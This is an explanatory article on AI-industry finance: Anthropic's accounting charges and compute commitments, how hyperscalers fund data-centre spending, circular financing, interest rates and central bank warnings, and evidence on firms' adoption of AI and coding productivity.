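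Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can swap the loan for 10 million shares, which are worth $100 each. If the share price rises to $500, those shares are worth $5 billion. The company now has to record a debt of $5 billion instead of $1 billion, and it books the $4 billion difference as a loss, even though it has not paid that money to anyone. When the investor swaps the loan for shares, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

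The charge is therefore a real cost to those shareholders, but it rises when the company does well. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic recorded such charges of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the charge accounted for $94.3 billion of the company's $104 billion net loss.

Cash gives a better idea of how much Anthropic has used up. By the end of June, it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used up only $9.4 billion.

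### Can every model make money while the company loses it?

A developer can lose money every year even if each of its models is a good investment, because it pays for the next model while selling the current one. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $2 billion the following year after the cost of serving it, and is then obsolete. If each new model costs three times as much as the last and also brings in twice its training cost, the developer spends $3 billion on the second model in the same year that it earns $2 billion from the first.

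| Year | Earned by the current model | Spent training the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $18 billion | $27 billion | −$9 billion |
| 5, if training costs stop growing | $54 billion | $27 billion | +$27 billion |

Every model doubles the money spent on it, yet the company's losses grow until training costs level off. If each dollar of training earns *m* dollars a year later, and training costs grow by a factor of *g* each year, the company's result is

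(*m* − *g*) × last year's training cost.

The company makes a profit only when *m* is larger than *g*. In the example, *m* is 2, and *g* is 3 until year 5, when it drops to 1.

The example assumes that the model sells for a full year. If a better one replaces it after six months, it breaks even, and if that happens after four months, it recovers two thirds of its training cost. Anthropic replaces its models faster than that. It offered Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. At the example's rate, two months of sales would recover a third of the training cost.

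This probably makes the problem look worse than it is. A small update is likely to reuse much of the earlier model's training, so it should cost far less than a new model. Customers also tend to move to the new version, so the company keeps their revenue. Because they move, nobody can cleanly divide revenue between successive models. Anthropic also does not publish results for each model.

What one can test is whether a period's sales pay for the compute of the period before. Anthropic spent about $5.0 billion on compute of all kinds in the second half of 2025. In the next six months it had $10.7 billion left after serving, marketing and resellers' fees. So even if all of the earlier compute had gone into building models, each dollar would have brought back more than two. The next period looks good too. If Anthropic kept 66% of its third-quarter revenue after the same costs, it had about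 $11.2 billion left from three months of sales, more than the $9.7 billion it spent on research in the whole first half. (The expensive short-term compute may have lowered that 66%.)

Anthropic's past research has therefore paid off quickly, but while its revenue was growing extraordinarily fast. The more doubtful part of the argument is year 5 of the table, when the developer stops increasing its spending and collects the profit. That would work only if its rivals stopped too. Otherwise it would lose customers to their better models, and *m* would fall along with *g*. The blogger thezvi thinks something like this happened on a small scale in the third quarter, when customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's rival Astra. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

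### Why the totals for future compute range from $440 billion to $900 billion

Anthropic has promised to buy far more compute than it uses now. It redacted the total in its first public prospectus, so journalists added up the contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reports on an earlier, confidential draft, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) cites a calculation by Fortune. Anthropic gave a figure in November.

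| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $441 billion | the part of seven contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel (Tully) |
| $475 billion | cloud contracts with major partners, without chip leases (Kahn) |
| $518 billion | deals with six partners in the September draft (CNA) |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of signed agreements, plus an estimate for Google's chips from 2028 (UA.News) |
| $630 billion | the same seven contracts in full (Tully) |
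| $782–807 billion | all the deals named in the October prospectus, including estimates (Tom's Hardware) |
| $900.9 billion | all purchase commitments and leases on 10 November (Observer) |

Much of the variation in these totals comes from what people chose to count. Including chip leases from Broadcom adds $161 billion. A deal with SpaceX's AI business is worth up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can leave it early, so it belongs in a total of possible spending, not fixed obligations. The totals also depend on their date, because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Between the September draft and the October prospectus, its SpaceX deal grew from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion and its Microsoft deal from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

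Anthropic's November total, the largest, leaves out another $125–150 billion that the company expects to spend on Google's chips and over $20 billion with the chip maker AMD. The company excluded both because neither deal has a fixed dollar amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Adding them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

Many of the contracts are *take-or-pay*: the buyer owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference. Its contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $431 billion, and it can end them only in serious circumstances, such as a major breach by the supplier. Tully estimates that 70% of the value of the contracts he counted is non-cancellable. CNA reports about 80% for the September total, including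 payments due regardless of use. If those shares also hold for the $900.9 billion, Anthropic owes roughly $630–720 billion regardless of demand.

The SpaceX contract is the most useful exception. It will cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery, but Anthropic can cancel it on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX can cancel too, which would be a problem for Anthropic if compute were still scarce.

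The payments are spread over nearly two decades. About $70 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and The Tribune reports that about $447.5 billion of the commitments in the 2 November filing is due before the end of 2030. That leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If its ratio of revenue to compute spending stayed at the third-quarter level, Anthropic would need nearly $200 billion of revenue a year to support that spending. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

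The revenue needed in the coming year is easier to reach. The same ratio implies about $121 billion, which Anthropic would reach if its revenue grew by about 25% each quarter. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. Sacra, which tracks private companies, estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion in October, so revenue was still growing as the fourth quarter began.

### Customers can leave, but Anthropic cannot

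About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. A few months later, its non-cancellable compute contracts were worth about 40 times that amount.

The risk is also concentrated in a few customers and sales channels. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models. Although customers can cut their spending, so far they have mostly increased it. Existing customers spent about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. Anthropic is also offering lower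 prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would make its income more predictable but reduce its margin somewhat.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast that if revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". For example, a developer with $10 billion of revenue might expect $100 billion next year and order compute worth 55% of that, or $55 billion. If revenue reached only $50 billion, the developer would be $5 billion short on its compute bill, even before paying staff.

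Anthropic now has enough money to survive a smaller mistake. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, it would have about $50 billion a year to spend on compute after its other cash costs, or $210 billion by the end of 2030. Its commitments for that period are about $237 billion higher, which is almost exactly what it held in September plus its share of the money from the listing. Anthropic could therefore keep paying for about four years without any growth, and for longer if it cancelled the SpaceX contract. After those four years, it would have no money left and roughly $450 billion still to pay. If annual revenue fell by $10 billion, the gap by 2030 would widen by up to $42 billion.

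Suppliers would bear some of the loss if Anthropic could not pay. Under one $63 billion arrangement, a new company buys Broadcom equipment with borrowed money and leases it to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that Broadcom has guaranteed part of the debt and could owe up to about $43 billion.

### OpenAI's less certain figures

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It has filed confidentially for a share sale, but has postponed the listing to 2027. Most of the figures below therefore come from unconfirmed press reports, and OpenAI's revenue and cash projections date from November 2025.

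| | Anthropic, from its prospectus | OpenAI, unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13 billion expected |
| Later revenue | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | target of $100 billion by 2027 |
| Cash flow in 2026 | +$6.6 billion from operations in nine months | −$14 billion projected for the year |
| Longer-term cash flow | no figure | −$115 billion in total by 2029, projected |
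| Compute plans | $900.9 billion of commitments, partly cancellable | $500 billion Stargate project, shared with partners |

The OpenAI revenue and cash figures come from DonanımHaber and may be far out of date. The same report put Anthropic's 2028 revenue target at $70 billion, and Anthropic was already earning at almost that annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI could have beaten its projections by as much, or spent far more than it planned.

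Some newer evidence suggests that the two companies' results have diverged. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses deepened while Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. The article does not give the size of OpenAI's losses, and they could include accounting charges like those behind Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss.

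The compute plans are even harder to compare. Stargate is an infrastructure programme, and OpenAI expects to share its costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, while Anthropic's total covers only its own purchases and leases. Without seeing OpenAI's contracts, an outsider cannot tell how much of the $500 billion OpenAI would owe if its customers bought less than it expects.

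## How spending beyond current revenue is financed

An AI developer that rents compute pays for it month by month, but the cloud company has to buy the chips first. It can use cash from its own business or raise money from outside investors. In any year,

capital expenditure = cash from operations kept for investment + outside finance.

The first term is the operating cash left after dividends, share buybacks and other uses, plus any savings from earlier years. Outside finance means new debt and new shares.

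If capex keeps growing faster than operating cash, the share of capex financed from outside must eventually rise. Suppose a company has $100 billion of operating cash, growing 20% a year, and $70 billion of capex, growing 60% a year. After one year, its operating cash still covers its capex, but the amount left for shareholders has fallen from $30 billion to $8 billion. After two years, it is $35 billion short, which is a fifth of its capex. After three, it is $114 billion short, which is 40% of its capex.

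Reuters estimates that the hyperscalers' yearly operating cash flow will rise by about $340 billion from 2025 to 2027, while their capex rises by about $534 billion. The extra operating cash would cover about 64 cents of each extra dollar of capex. The other $194 billion a year would have to come from smaller payouts to shareholders, savings or outside finance. Murugaboopathy found that Big Tech was already returning its smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years.

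Bank of America expects hyperscaler capex of up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24 (2026). The shortfall equals 14% of capex, before any dividends or buybacks. On this forecast, the largest companies would still fund most of their capex themselves.

### Third-quarter results

The four hyperscalers published their third-quarter results at the end of October 2026. The capex figures in the table come from AktienCheck's *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, and the share-price declines come from Business Standard.

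| Company | Cloud revenue growth | Capex | Free cash flow | Share price after results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 39% | $77.3 billion | −$42.4 billion over twelve months | −7% |
| Alphabet | 103% | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | −13% |
| Microsoft | 48% | $39.4 billion | positive | up over 5% after hours, then little changed |
| Meta | no public cloud | $33.9 billion | negative | −6% |

Alphabet had the fastest cloud growth and the largest fall in its share price. Google Cloud's operating profit more than tripled, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to IT Masters Mag (2026), but that $7.5 billion increase was much smaller than the rise in Alphabet's capex, which was about $27 billion. A cloud business can report a high profit while its owner runs short of cash, because only the year's depreciation on equipment is deducted from profit, while the full purchase price is deducted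 from cash flow.

The 103% growth also includes sales of Google's own chips to other data centre operators, as TelecomTV points out, so it overstates how fast Google's rental business grew.

IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine during the quarter, so some of its cash shortfall had little to do with data centres. Without the fine, free cash flow would have been about −$3.9 billion, still a steep drop from +$24.6 billion a year earlier.

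Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the quarter, over four times its shortfall, and ended with $265.1 billion in cash and securities. Investors were more worried about 2027. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) cites one who said that capex of $300 billion could scare the market. If Alphabet spent that much and its operating cash stayed at the third-quarter rate, it would be $131 billion short, about half of its cash and securities.

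**Amazon's** free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 (Amazon, 2025) to −$42.4 billion in the following twelve months. Purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion between the two periods, so operating cash flow must have risen by about $37.6 billion, which covered only 40% of the extra spending.

Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, and the only one whose shares did not fall. Its cloud business grew less than half as fast as Google's, which suggests that investors cared more about cash than about cloud growth. This is weak evidence, because Alphabet's search advertising also disappointed investors.

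**Meta** spent the least, but it has no cloud customers whose contracts could reassure investors.

### Bonds and new shares

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, in the first nine months of 2026. LaC News24 reports that Goldman Sachs expects the five companies' debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

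The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, uses a broader definition that also covers other borrowers. It counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such borrowing makes up about 31% of the investment-grade debt non-financial companies have issued this year, up from less than 6% in 2023.

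If demand for AI is weaker than expected, a hyperscaler's shareholders lose first. Amazon owes interest on its bonds even if a data centre stands half empty, but it can pay from its retail income. Its bondholders lose only if the whole company gets into financial trouble. Lenders to a specialist AI cloud such as CoreWeave are much more exposed because it has no retail or advertising business to fall back on. Investors seem to have recognised this risk. Mint's *Will Fed chair Kevin Warsh’s AI optimism put him in a corner* reports that the yields on CoreWeave's debt surged in October, which means investors demanded a higher return for holding it.

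A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares, so shareholders bear the whole risk. Alphabet announced in June that it would raise about $85 billion in its first share sale in over two decades, according to Financial Express' *Why Google shares plunged over 10%*. Business Standard reports that Meta is considering a $95 billion share sale, which would pay for about eight months of its capex at the third-quarter rate.

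These share sales are small relative to the companies' market values. Alphabet was still worth about $3.3 trillion after its 13% fall erased $500 billion, so an $85 billion sale is roughly 2.5% of its value. Existing shareholders give up a small part of future profits, but the company borrows less, which reduces the risk to its lenders.

### Leases, private credit and special-purpose companies

A hyperscaler can also have another company borrow to build a data centre. In a typical deal, investors set up a *special-purpose company*, which exists only to own one project. This company borrows money, builds the data centre and leases it to the hyperscaler, whose rent repays the lenders. The loans often come from *private credit*, meaning funds that lend directly to companies instead of buying bonds that trade on a market.

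Suppose such a company raises $1 billion from its owners and $9 billion from lenders. During the lease, the hyperscaler must pay rent even if it has no use for the building, so it bears the loss from weak demand. If the lease ends when the company still owes $4 billion and the data centre is worth only $2 billion, the owners lose everything and the lenders lose $2 billion of what they are owed. That loss falls first on the lenders who agreed to be repaid last in exchange for a higher interest rate.

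High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private-debt funds hold these riskier loans, according to Lichtenberg. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the sector, but that includes lending to the big technology firms and to utilities, so the banks' likely losses are far smaller.

Another risk is that loans come due before the assets they financed have paid for themselves. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans maturing between 2027 and 2029. A borrower who spent the money on chips would be offering the next lender chips several years old as collateral. Some companies have already shelved planned bond sales.

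Much of what the big companies have promised does not appear in their accounts as debt. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have

- more than $1 trillion in leases that they have signed but that have not started, and
- more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and *residual value guarantees*, which are promises to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount on a later date.

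Their ordinary debt is only around $800 billion. The comparison overstates the promises, however, because the Fed adds up future payments without discounting them. A lease at $10 billion a year for 15 years counts as $150 billion, but at a 10% cost of capital the payments are worth $76 billion today. The total also counts each guarantee at its maximum, though a company might never have to pay anything on it.

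Customers have also made commitments to the cloud companies, signing contracts for future services worth $561 billion with Google Cloud, according to CNA, and $677 billion with Microsoft, according to IT Masters Mag. These contracts protect the cloud companies if demand falls, but only as long as the customers can pay. AI developers are among the largest of these customers, and, as Anthropic's accounts show, most of their own customers can leave at short notice.

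A residual value guarantee moves risk from lenders to chip makers. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains that GPU makers offer such guarantees to help AI companies buy their chips. Suppose a lender accepts $100 million of chips as security because the maker guarantees that they will be worth at least $40 million in three years. If they are then worth $15 million, the maker owes $25 million. The maker would probably face many such claims at once while its own sales were falling, because weak demand for compute lowers both the price of old chips and the sales of new ones.

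### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Chip makers and cloud companies also buy shares in AI companies, which then spend the money on chips or compute from the same investors. People call this *circular financing*.

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit, and it owns shares that it values at $10 billion. But its cash has fallen by $3 billion, because it has in effect swapped chips for shares. If the developer later fails, the chip maker writes off the $10 billion, which cancels the $7 billion profit it reported earlier and leaves a loss of $3 billion, the cost of making the chips.

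Such deals can make demand seem to grow faster than it does. For example, the chip maker might have $100 billion of revenue one year, all from independent customers, and the next year have $105 billion from them plus $15 billion from companies it funded. Its total revenue would grow by 20%, but its revenue from independent customers would grow by only 5%.

A supplier's profits can depend on the same company both as a customer and as an investment. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic also buys cloud services from Amazon, so if Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon would earn less from its data centres and have to write down its stake at the same time. The $53.4 billion did not help pay for data centres, because most of it was a change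 in the value of shares Amazon still owned.

These deals have a reasonable defence. A young company may have more demand than it can serve and too little money to buy capacity. Its suppliers know the market well and can often raise money more cheaply than it can. They also risk their own money, which gives them a reason to pick customers who will succeed. If some of those customers fail, the losses do less harm to the financial system when rich companies such as Nvidia and Google bear them than when banks do. The Fed makes this last point in its November report, according to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026), but adds that the big companies' exposure may be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets suggest.

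A good test of whether circular money matters is whether the customer could have paid without it. Anthropic passes this test for now, because in the first nine months of 2026 its revenue was well above its compute bill and its operations brought in more cash than they used. Its customers therefore paid for the compute, regardless of who owned its shares. Outside investors also supplied about three quarters of the $107 billion it raised in its listing and the private sale to its partners.

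It is still unclear whether Anthropic can pay the much larger amounts it has promised for later years. If its revenue grows too slowly, it would have to draw on the money from its share sales, part of which came from its suppliers. The test is harder to apply to AI companies that do not publish accounts, including OpenAI.

### Interest rates as a brake

When interest rates rise, lenders and shareholders demand a higher return, so a data centre has to earn slightly more. In the earlier example of a $1 billion data centre, raising the cost of capital from 10% to 11% adds $7 million to the $311 million of required revenue. If the chips last one year less, that adds $31 million. The effect of interest is small because most of an owner's yearly cost goes on replacing the chips, which wear out too quickly for interest to build up as it does on a thirty-year mortgage.

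Higher rates matter more to companies that need to refinance their loans or that depend on a high share price to raise money. A dollar of profit 15 years from now is worth 24 cents today at a 10% cost of capital, but only 16 cents at 13%. A company whose profits lie mostly in the distant future can therefore lose a third of its value without any change in its business.

Economists disagree about how much this will slow the AI boom. The Fed raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September 2026, its first increase since 2023, and then held it at 3.75–4% in October. Hindustan Times' *The Fed’s AI Puzzle* reports two views:

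- William English, a former Fed economist, thinks that companies care little about modest rate increases because they expect very high returns and want to be first.
- Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, is sceptical of that view. "Interest rates get in the cracks," he said, and he pointed out that borrowing costs had jumped for some riskier companies since September.

English could be right about a hyperscaler with $265 billion in cash, and Warsh could be right about an AI cloud that has to borrow for every new building. As the hyperscalers rely more on outside money, Warsh's argument will apply to them too.

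The boom is also pushing interest rates up. Data centres need chips, memory, electricity and copper, and demand for these has raised prices elsewhere in the economy. Mint reports that personal computers and related equipment cost 9.7% more than a year earlier. Warsh said in October that AI spending was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side", according to The Pulse of NH's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI ‘shock’ for economy*. If AI raises prices before it raises productivity, the Fed may have to keep rates high while companies are still paying for the data centres.

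Rates could also rise if AI succeeds. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that expecting fast growth would by itself raise *real* interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. With less saving and more borrowing, the price of money goes up. A standard formula for this is

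r = ρ + γ × g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its appeal as people get richer.

Raising expected growth from 2% to 5% a year raises the real interest rate by three percentage points if γ is 1 and by six if γ is 2. Adding these to the 10% cost of capital in the example raises required revenue from $311 million to $332 million (7%) or $355 million (14%). A data centre's owner could easily cover either increase if fast growth also made its customers richer. Covering it would be much harder for an owner that had fixed its rents for years ahead but still had to refinance its debt.

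Companies' demand for money would also push interest rates up. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said that permanently faster productivity growth could raise rates by making firms want to invest more, even if inflation fell (quoted in Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

US government bond yields have risen considerably since the spring, but this does not prove that investors expect such growth. Inflation alone could explain much of the increase. It reached 3.7% in September, partly because a war raised oil prices.

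### Central banks' assessments

In October 2025, before borrowing rose sharply, the Bank of England warned of a growing risk of a sharp fall in share prices, according to The Independent's *Is there an AI bubble?*. The Bank thought that shortages of electricity, data or chips could slow AI's progress, and that new technology could reduce the need for the data centres under construction. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said the same week that share prices were approaching the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier.

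By November 2026, the Fed's Financial Stability Report included its first section on borrowing for data centres. The report compared the investment boom with the construction of telecom networks in the late 1990s. Investment may soon be growing faster than it did then. The main difference is that the hyperscalers have strong cash flows, which let them avoid much borrowing until this year. The Fed still describes the banking system as sound and resilient.

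In a small survey in the same report, 87% of respondents (about 20 of 23) named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% (10 of 20) in the spring. Respondents had several different risks in mind, including cyberattacks, so the result does not measure how many expect AI investment to lose money.

Fed governor Michael Barr is concerned that nobody knows exactly who would bear the losses. In a speech on 16 November, he said this uncertainty could worsen a sell-off, because investors who cannot tell which funds are in trouble may pull out of all of them. Hedge funds could add to the problem. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that their borrowing is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) explains that if AI shares fell sharply, some of these funds might have to sell other assets to repay their loans.

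On the same day, Warsh described three ways AI could affect the economy. In the first, productivity rises and most people benefit. In the second, growth is fast but many workers lose their jobs. In the third, AI disappoints. After heavy investment, "expected returns could turn down", and falling share prices would then slow the economy and raise unemployment. He said the economy would recover in time, but without the productivity gains. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reports that he called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", and he gave no probabilities.

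The Fed could cut interest rates if the third scenario came true, but this might not save the investments. Krugman points out in *Warning* that the Fed cut rates repeatedly as the internet bubble burst. Technology shares rallied briefly but then kept falling, and the Nasdaq index took well over a decade to return to its 2000 peak. In the case of the example data centre, cutting the cost of capital from 10% to 7% lowers required revenue by only about 7%, so the owner would still lose money if rents fell by a fifth.

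## How more capable models turn into more revenue

Lenders and shareholders can cover the gap between AI spending and AI revenue for several years, but eventually customers have to pay for the data centres. How much they pay depends on four factors:

AI revenue = value of the work models can do × share of that work done with AI × gain per dollar of work × share of the gain that AI companies keep.

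Suppose people earn $2 trillion a year for work that models could do well enough (these numbers are invented). If employers use AI for 20% of that work, and it cuts the cost of that portion by 30%, not counting what they pay for the AI, they save $120 billion a year. If AI companies receive a quarter of those savings, their revenue is $30 billion a year.

Because the factors multiply, revenue can grow much faster than any one of them. If all four rise by half, revenue rises about fivefold. A better model can raise the first three together. The fourth depends mostly on what rivals offer, and it can fall while the others rise.

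### How a small gain in reliability can open a market

For example, a clerk might process supplier invoices at a cost to her employer of $5 each, including the cost of her occasional mistakes. An AI company offers to do the same job for 50 cents an invoice. But each invoice takes 20 steps, such as matching the order and choosing the tax code, and one wrong step spoils the result, which then costs $100 to fix. Checking the model's work takes as long as doing it from scratch, so the employer has to either use its work unchecked or not use it at all.

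If a model gets each step of a 20-step invoice right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole invoice right 0.99^20 ≈ 82% of the time. The errors in the other 18% of invoices make it far more expensive than a clerk.

| Steps done correctly | Invoices done correctly | Average cost per invoice, with mistakes | Saving compared with the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81.8% | $18.71 | none |
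| 99.5% | 90.5% | $10.04 | none |
| 99.8% | 96.1% | $4.42 | $0.58 |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | $2.48 | $2.52 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | $0.70 | $4.30 |

Between the second and third rows, the model goes from worthless to slightly cheaper than the clerk, though its score on a benchmark of single steps rises by only 0.3 percentage points. Halving the error rate again, to 0.1% of steps, more than quadruples the saving.

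The threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a spoiled invoice cost $10 instead of $100, the model would be worth using once it got about 97% of steps right. This is probably one reason AI caught on early in drafting and programming, where a person can often spot and fix an error cheaply.

Reaching high reliability through scale alone takes a lot of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model, in which many steps must all succeed. It calculates from a standard scaling law that halving an AI model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Better training methods and letting the AI model reason for longer can reduce that figure.

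An employer may therefore switch to AI quite suddenly, but total AI revenue rises more smoothly because different jobs have different thresholds. Revenue would jump only if a model passed many thresholds at about the same time, or passed the threshold for a very large occupation.

### How many firms use AI, and how much they spend

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by firms. Every two weeks, it sends questions to 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

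The Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. It then asked about AI in "any of its business functions", which immediately raised the figure to around 17%. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a surge that did not happen. In October 2026, after a presidential order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". The new term seems to have made little difference, since 25.0% said yes in the survey period that ended on 1 November.

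Counting workers instead of firms gives a higher figure for AI use, because large firms use AI more. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in a survey of individuals, about 41% said they used generative AI for work. Some of them presumably worked for firms that reported not using AI.

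Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. In late April 2026, 23.0% expected to be using AI within six months, and 24.6% were using it by October. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans for the first half of 2025 also proved accurate.

But adoption is growing far more slowly than revenue. The share of firms using AI rose by about 40% in eleven months, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier. That revenue growth therefore came mainly from existing customers spending more, rather than from new adopters.

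Spending per user varies widely. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 86% of graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses use AI, but 73% of those users rely on free tools or pay less than $100 a month. At one software company, AI coding tools cost $856 per developer per month by April 2026. An AI company can therefore increase its revenue a great deal without new customers, provided that its existing customers find heavy use worthwhile.

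### Faster coding and finished software

The $856 figure comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, their company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on AI use.

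By April 2026, the average developer at the company was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. AI may not have caused all of this increase, because other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

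The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with experience. But He and colleagues consider the company so favourable to AI that its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

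As output grew, spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but slower damage to the code would not show up in this measure.

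A pull request is also only a step toward a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how far the gains carry through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

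| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean that they only work in fixed proportions. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

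[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the supply from the previous stage rises by 1%. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%, because reviewers then limit output.

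More releases do not guarantee more users either. The number of new apps has grown in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four.

How much an employer should be willing to pay for AI depends on whether the real gain is the increase in pull requests or the increase in final output. Suppose a developer costs $15,000 a month (an invented figure). If 46% more pull requests means 46% more value, AI is worth $6,900 a month and the $856 bill is 12% of the gain. In the GitHub data, pull requests rose by 150% and releases by 30%, a fifth as much. If only a fifth of the gain reaches the employer's final output, AI is worth about $1,380 a month and the bill is 62% of the gain. AI companies could earn several times as much from each developer in the first case, but in the second they would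 soon reach the limit of what employers should be willing to pay unless AI also made review faster.

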